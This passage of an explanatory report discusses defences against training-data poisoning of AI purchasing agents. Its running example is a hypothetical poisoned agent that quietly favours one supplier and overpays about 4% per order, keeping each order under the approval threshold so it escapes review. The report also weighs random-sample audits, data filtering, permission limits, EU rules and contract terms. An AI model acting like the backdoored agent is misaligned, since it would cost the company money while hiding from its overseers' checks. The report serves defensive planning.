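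The overpayment could go on for a long time. If 20 of the 200 weekly orders are for the affected product line, their average value is €1,500, and the agent pays 4% too much, the extra cost is €60 per order, or €1,200 a week. That is about €62,000 a year, and no single order comes near the approval threshold.

A buyer could look for this by choosing ten orders at random each week and comparing them with all the quotes received. One order in ten is affected, so the chance that the sample includes at least one is

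1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The buyer would then have to notice that the agent had passed over a cheaper quote and decide whether there was a good reason, such as faster delivery. Several cases involving the same supplier would be more convincing than one. This check would also catch an agent that had become careless, but it requires the company to keep every quote, including those the agent rejected.

### Where to put the effort

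Official bodies recommend both checking training data and limiting agents, but they differ in emphasis. In their 2025 guidance, the agencies write that people who train and fine-tune models must treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to treat a model as an untrusted component and design the rest of the system to limit the harm from bad outputs. Hu and colleagues reached a similar view from experiments with command-line agents.

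The best argument for protecting the training data is that it can prevent harms that look like normal work. If nobody trains the agent to favour one supplier, the company doesn't have to find a €60 overpayment among thousands of orders. Prevention can also protect many companies at once, because so many agents share a few base models. If someone finds an attack, good records make it easier to trace the bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it, which Vassilev and colleagues call "poison forensics".

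But data checks have to recognise the poison or identify a dishonest source. Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data. The Atlantic Council's *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (2025) argues that existing security practices could reduce many risks to AI data, but that poisoning is an exception because it requires filtering that those practices don't cover well. The agencies call the filtering of training data for large models "a best-effort endeavor".

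What an organisation should do first seems to depend on which part of the system it controls. The pump maker can't inspect the web text behind its base model, but it can change its agent's permissions today, which would stop the most destructive actions in the table. It should do that first, then spend the rest of its budget on the traces it buys and on sampling orders. A developer whose model runs in thousands of companies has much more reason to invest in cleaning data and in the model scanners described in *Cleaning data and scanning models*, because it can't know how carefully each customer will limit its agent.

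### When the buyer could not inspect the data

The 2025 guidance makes organisations responsible for ensuring that the data they use contains no malicious material. This is reasonable when a company has bought traces and can inspect them, but makes little sense when it rents a finished agent. For finished models, the agencies instead expect the developer to give assurances about its data and, ideally, evidence that its filters work.

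Under the 2026 amendments, EU law will soon require providers of high-risk systems to agree in writing with suppliers of models, tools, services or components on what information and technical access the suppliers will give. It exempts suppliers of free, open-source tools and components, but not of general-purpose models. The rule does not mention training datasets by name, so it is uncertain whether a vendor of traces would count as supplying a component or service.

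A company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one can also demand documentation, details of known failure modes and access for testing from the original provider. The original provider does not have this duty if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Breaching either set of duties can lead to fines.

None of this is likely to help the pump maker with its purchasing agent, because the agent is probably not high-risk. The company's position will depend mainly on its contracts and on general law. The agencies advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for an agent's errors, but warn that it can be hard to trace which component caused an action.

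A contract that compensates the customer only if it proves poisoning would therefore be of little use, since even Cohere could not establish why the Qwen model behaved as it did. The pump maker would do better to ask for terms that apply whenever the agent exceeds its agreed permissions, whatever the cause, and that require the vendor to preserve the model version and help investigate. The vendor could fairly refuse to pay for losses that the pump maker made possible by giving the agent access it didn't need. It would still be difficult to cover losses from an agent that consistently chose a more expensive supplier, because each order would be within its permissions.
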